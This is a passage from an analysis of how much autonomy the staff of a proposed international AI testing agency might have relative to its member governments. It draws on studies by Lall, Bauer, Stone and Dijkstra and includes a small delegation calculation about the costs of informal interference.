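In the book he instead estimated the effect of autonomy on performance and the effect of performance on autonomy together, and found evidence of both. A typical increase in autonomy raised an institution from the middle of the performance ranking to the 86th percentile. He describes the effect of performance on autonomy as weaker because it was statistically significant in only 8 of 21 versions of the analysis, but a typical increase in performance moved an institution from the middle of the autonomy ranking to the 95th percentile. The evidence that autonomy improves performance is more consistent, but the estimates don't show that this effect is larger.

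The staff of a new AI agency may therefore have to earn much of their freedom. A director may be better able to withstand any backlash from testing a powerful member's model if the agency has first run a few tests that governments found accurate and useful.

The survey's answers about how much the staff decide may be biased. They came from the heads of the institutions or people who worked closely with them, and those at successful institutions may have been readier to credit the staff with taking the lead. Lall also counts money from private sources as a sign of autonomy because governments can't withdraw it, so a secretariat that relied on donations from AI developers would score well on this measure.

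### Do the results apply to inspectors?

Most of the institutions that Lall studied help countries, whereas an inspector may report that a member has broken the rules. Even a well-run inspection can threaten a government, so governments may want tighter control over inspectors for reasons unrelated to performance.

Lall's book contains some evidence for this. About a quarter of the institutions monitor whether states comply with policies, and these tended to have less autonomy in practice (a correlation of −0.35). Lall explains autonomy partly by how hard it is for governments to watch the staff at work, and he classes monitoring compliance as a task they can watch easily, unlike running field operations or handing out money. The association was too weak to be statistically reliable once he controlled for other factors.

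In the 2017 article, organisations whose work was technically complex had more autonomy, which is more encouraging for AI testers. Governments find it difficult to write proposals on subjects they barely understand, or to see whom a technical proposal will hurt. Both findings would apply to an AI agency, because its testers would do highly technical work in order to check on the members or their companies. Their expertise would also protect them least from states with their own strong testing institutes, which are the governments most likely to object.

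Lall found that an organisation's other source of freedom is its allies. Charities, companies, researchers and other international bodies can lobby governments on its behalf, draw attention to interference and supply money or skills. Lall measured how much real work the partners did, whether they shared the organisation's field and geographical reach, and how their resources compared with its own. At the FAO, 58 per cent of partnerships were purely symbolic, and an official told Lall that most partners had different aims or no meaningful relationship with the organisation.

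An AI agency could look for allies among universities, national institutes and businesses that depend on safe models. AI developers would be the partners with the most money and skill, but their aims differ from the agency's when it finds something wrong.

### Why the two organs compete

Officials also differ in how much influence they seek. The book *Conceptualizing and Explaining Bureaucratic Influence* (Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach, 2020) compares eight international bureaucracies, drawing on more than 100 interviews, and sorts the habits of their staffs into four "administrative styles". In the invented case, a director with a *servant* style would wait for instructions from the council. An *advocate* would press for the policy the test results seemed to require. A *consolidator* would care more about the agency's mandate, budget and standing. An *entrepreneur* would pursue both the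 policy and the agency's position.

In *Means of bureaucratic influence*, Bauer (2024) treats these informal habits and formal autonomy as two separate sources of influence. This helps explain Lall's finding that the rules are a poor guide to practice. But Bauer measures the staff's potential for influence, not how much they changed any particular policy, so the study can't show which style would serve an AI agency best.

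A consolidator is likely to clash with a council over who has authority, and an advocate over policy. But the earlier calculation suggests that many disputes between the staff and the council are actually disputes between governments. In that calculation, the majority wanted the staff to decide because the staff's views were close to its own, while the home government preferred the council because it expected to lose less there. When the chemical weapons agency's members gave its staff the task of identifying who was responsible for attacks, the staff gained power, but the dispute that decided the matter was between Western governments and Russia.

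How much choice a technical finding leaves the council also matters. A government that dislikes the result can defend its interests without attacking the staff if the council still has real choices about what to do. When the finding almost settles the judgement, governments have to fight over the finding itself.

### Who gains from informal coordination

Staff need intelligence, access and money from governments, and governments need staff who can draft a text or give a finding credibility. Both therefore have reasons to talk before the council meets, but these talks may not serve the members who aren't part of them.

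The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, but the political scientist Randall Stone found that American interests affected the size, terms and enforcement of the Fund's loans. In his account, formal rules apply in ordinary times, but the leading state takes control informally when its vital interests are at stake. Weaker states accept this because they want the leading state to stay in the organisation.

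The model of delegation can show why a majority of the council might leave decisions to the staff even if a powerful government sometimes interferes. Suppose that the staff decide with a bias of 0.05, but that in one case in ten a powerful government privately gets them to set the restriction 0.25 lower than they intended. The majority's average loss rises from 0.0025 to about 0.006, still well below the 0.016 it would lose if the council took every decision on the staff's advice. The majority would be better off taking the decisions back only if the powerful government interfered in more than about 36 per cent of cases.

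The calculation gives every case equal weight. Stone's argument is a good reason to doubt that assumption, because a government with this kind of influence will use it when the stakes are high. The secretariat could work well for the majority in nine cases out of ten and fail in the one that concerned the most dangerous model of the year.

The political scientist Hylke Dijkstra has examined a different partnership, in which some states work with a secretariat to get their way against others. These states gain from the secretariat's expertise and formal powers, and its staff gain influence. Dijkstra calls this collusion. The usual picture of governments opposing staff leaves it out. In the example above, staff whose bias was 0.05 would find natural allies in the majority and could expect opposition from the developer's home government.

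Such an alliance may still benefit the whole membership, as when a private tip leads inspectors to evidence that every member can examine. The other members gain much less if the private contact decides which cases the staff drop or how they word a conclusion. Members can more easily tell which has happened if the staff record who approached them, what each person asked for and how the staff responded. A confidential record open to the whole council would protect sources better than a public one, though some governments would then prefer to make requests by telephone to avoid leaving a written trace.

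Lall's figures don't show how often these alliances help everyone. He asked whether an institution's staff draft the budget and propose policies, but not which government they consult first, so a secretariat that had freed itself from most of its members by relying on one could appear highly autonomous in his data.
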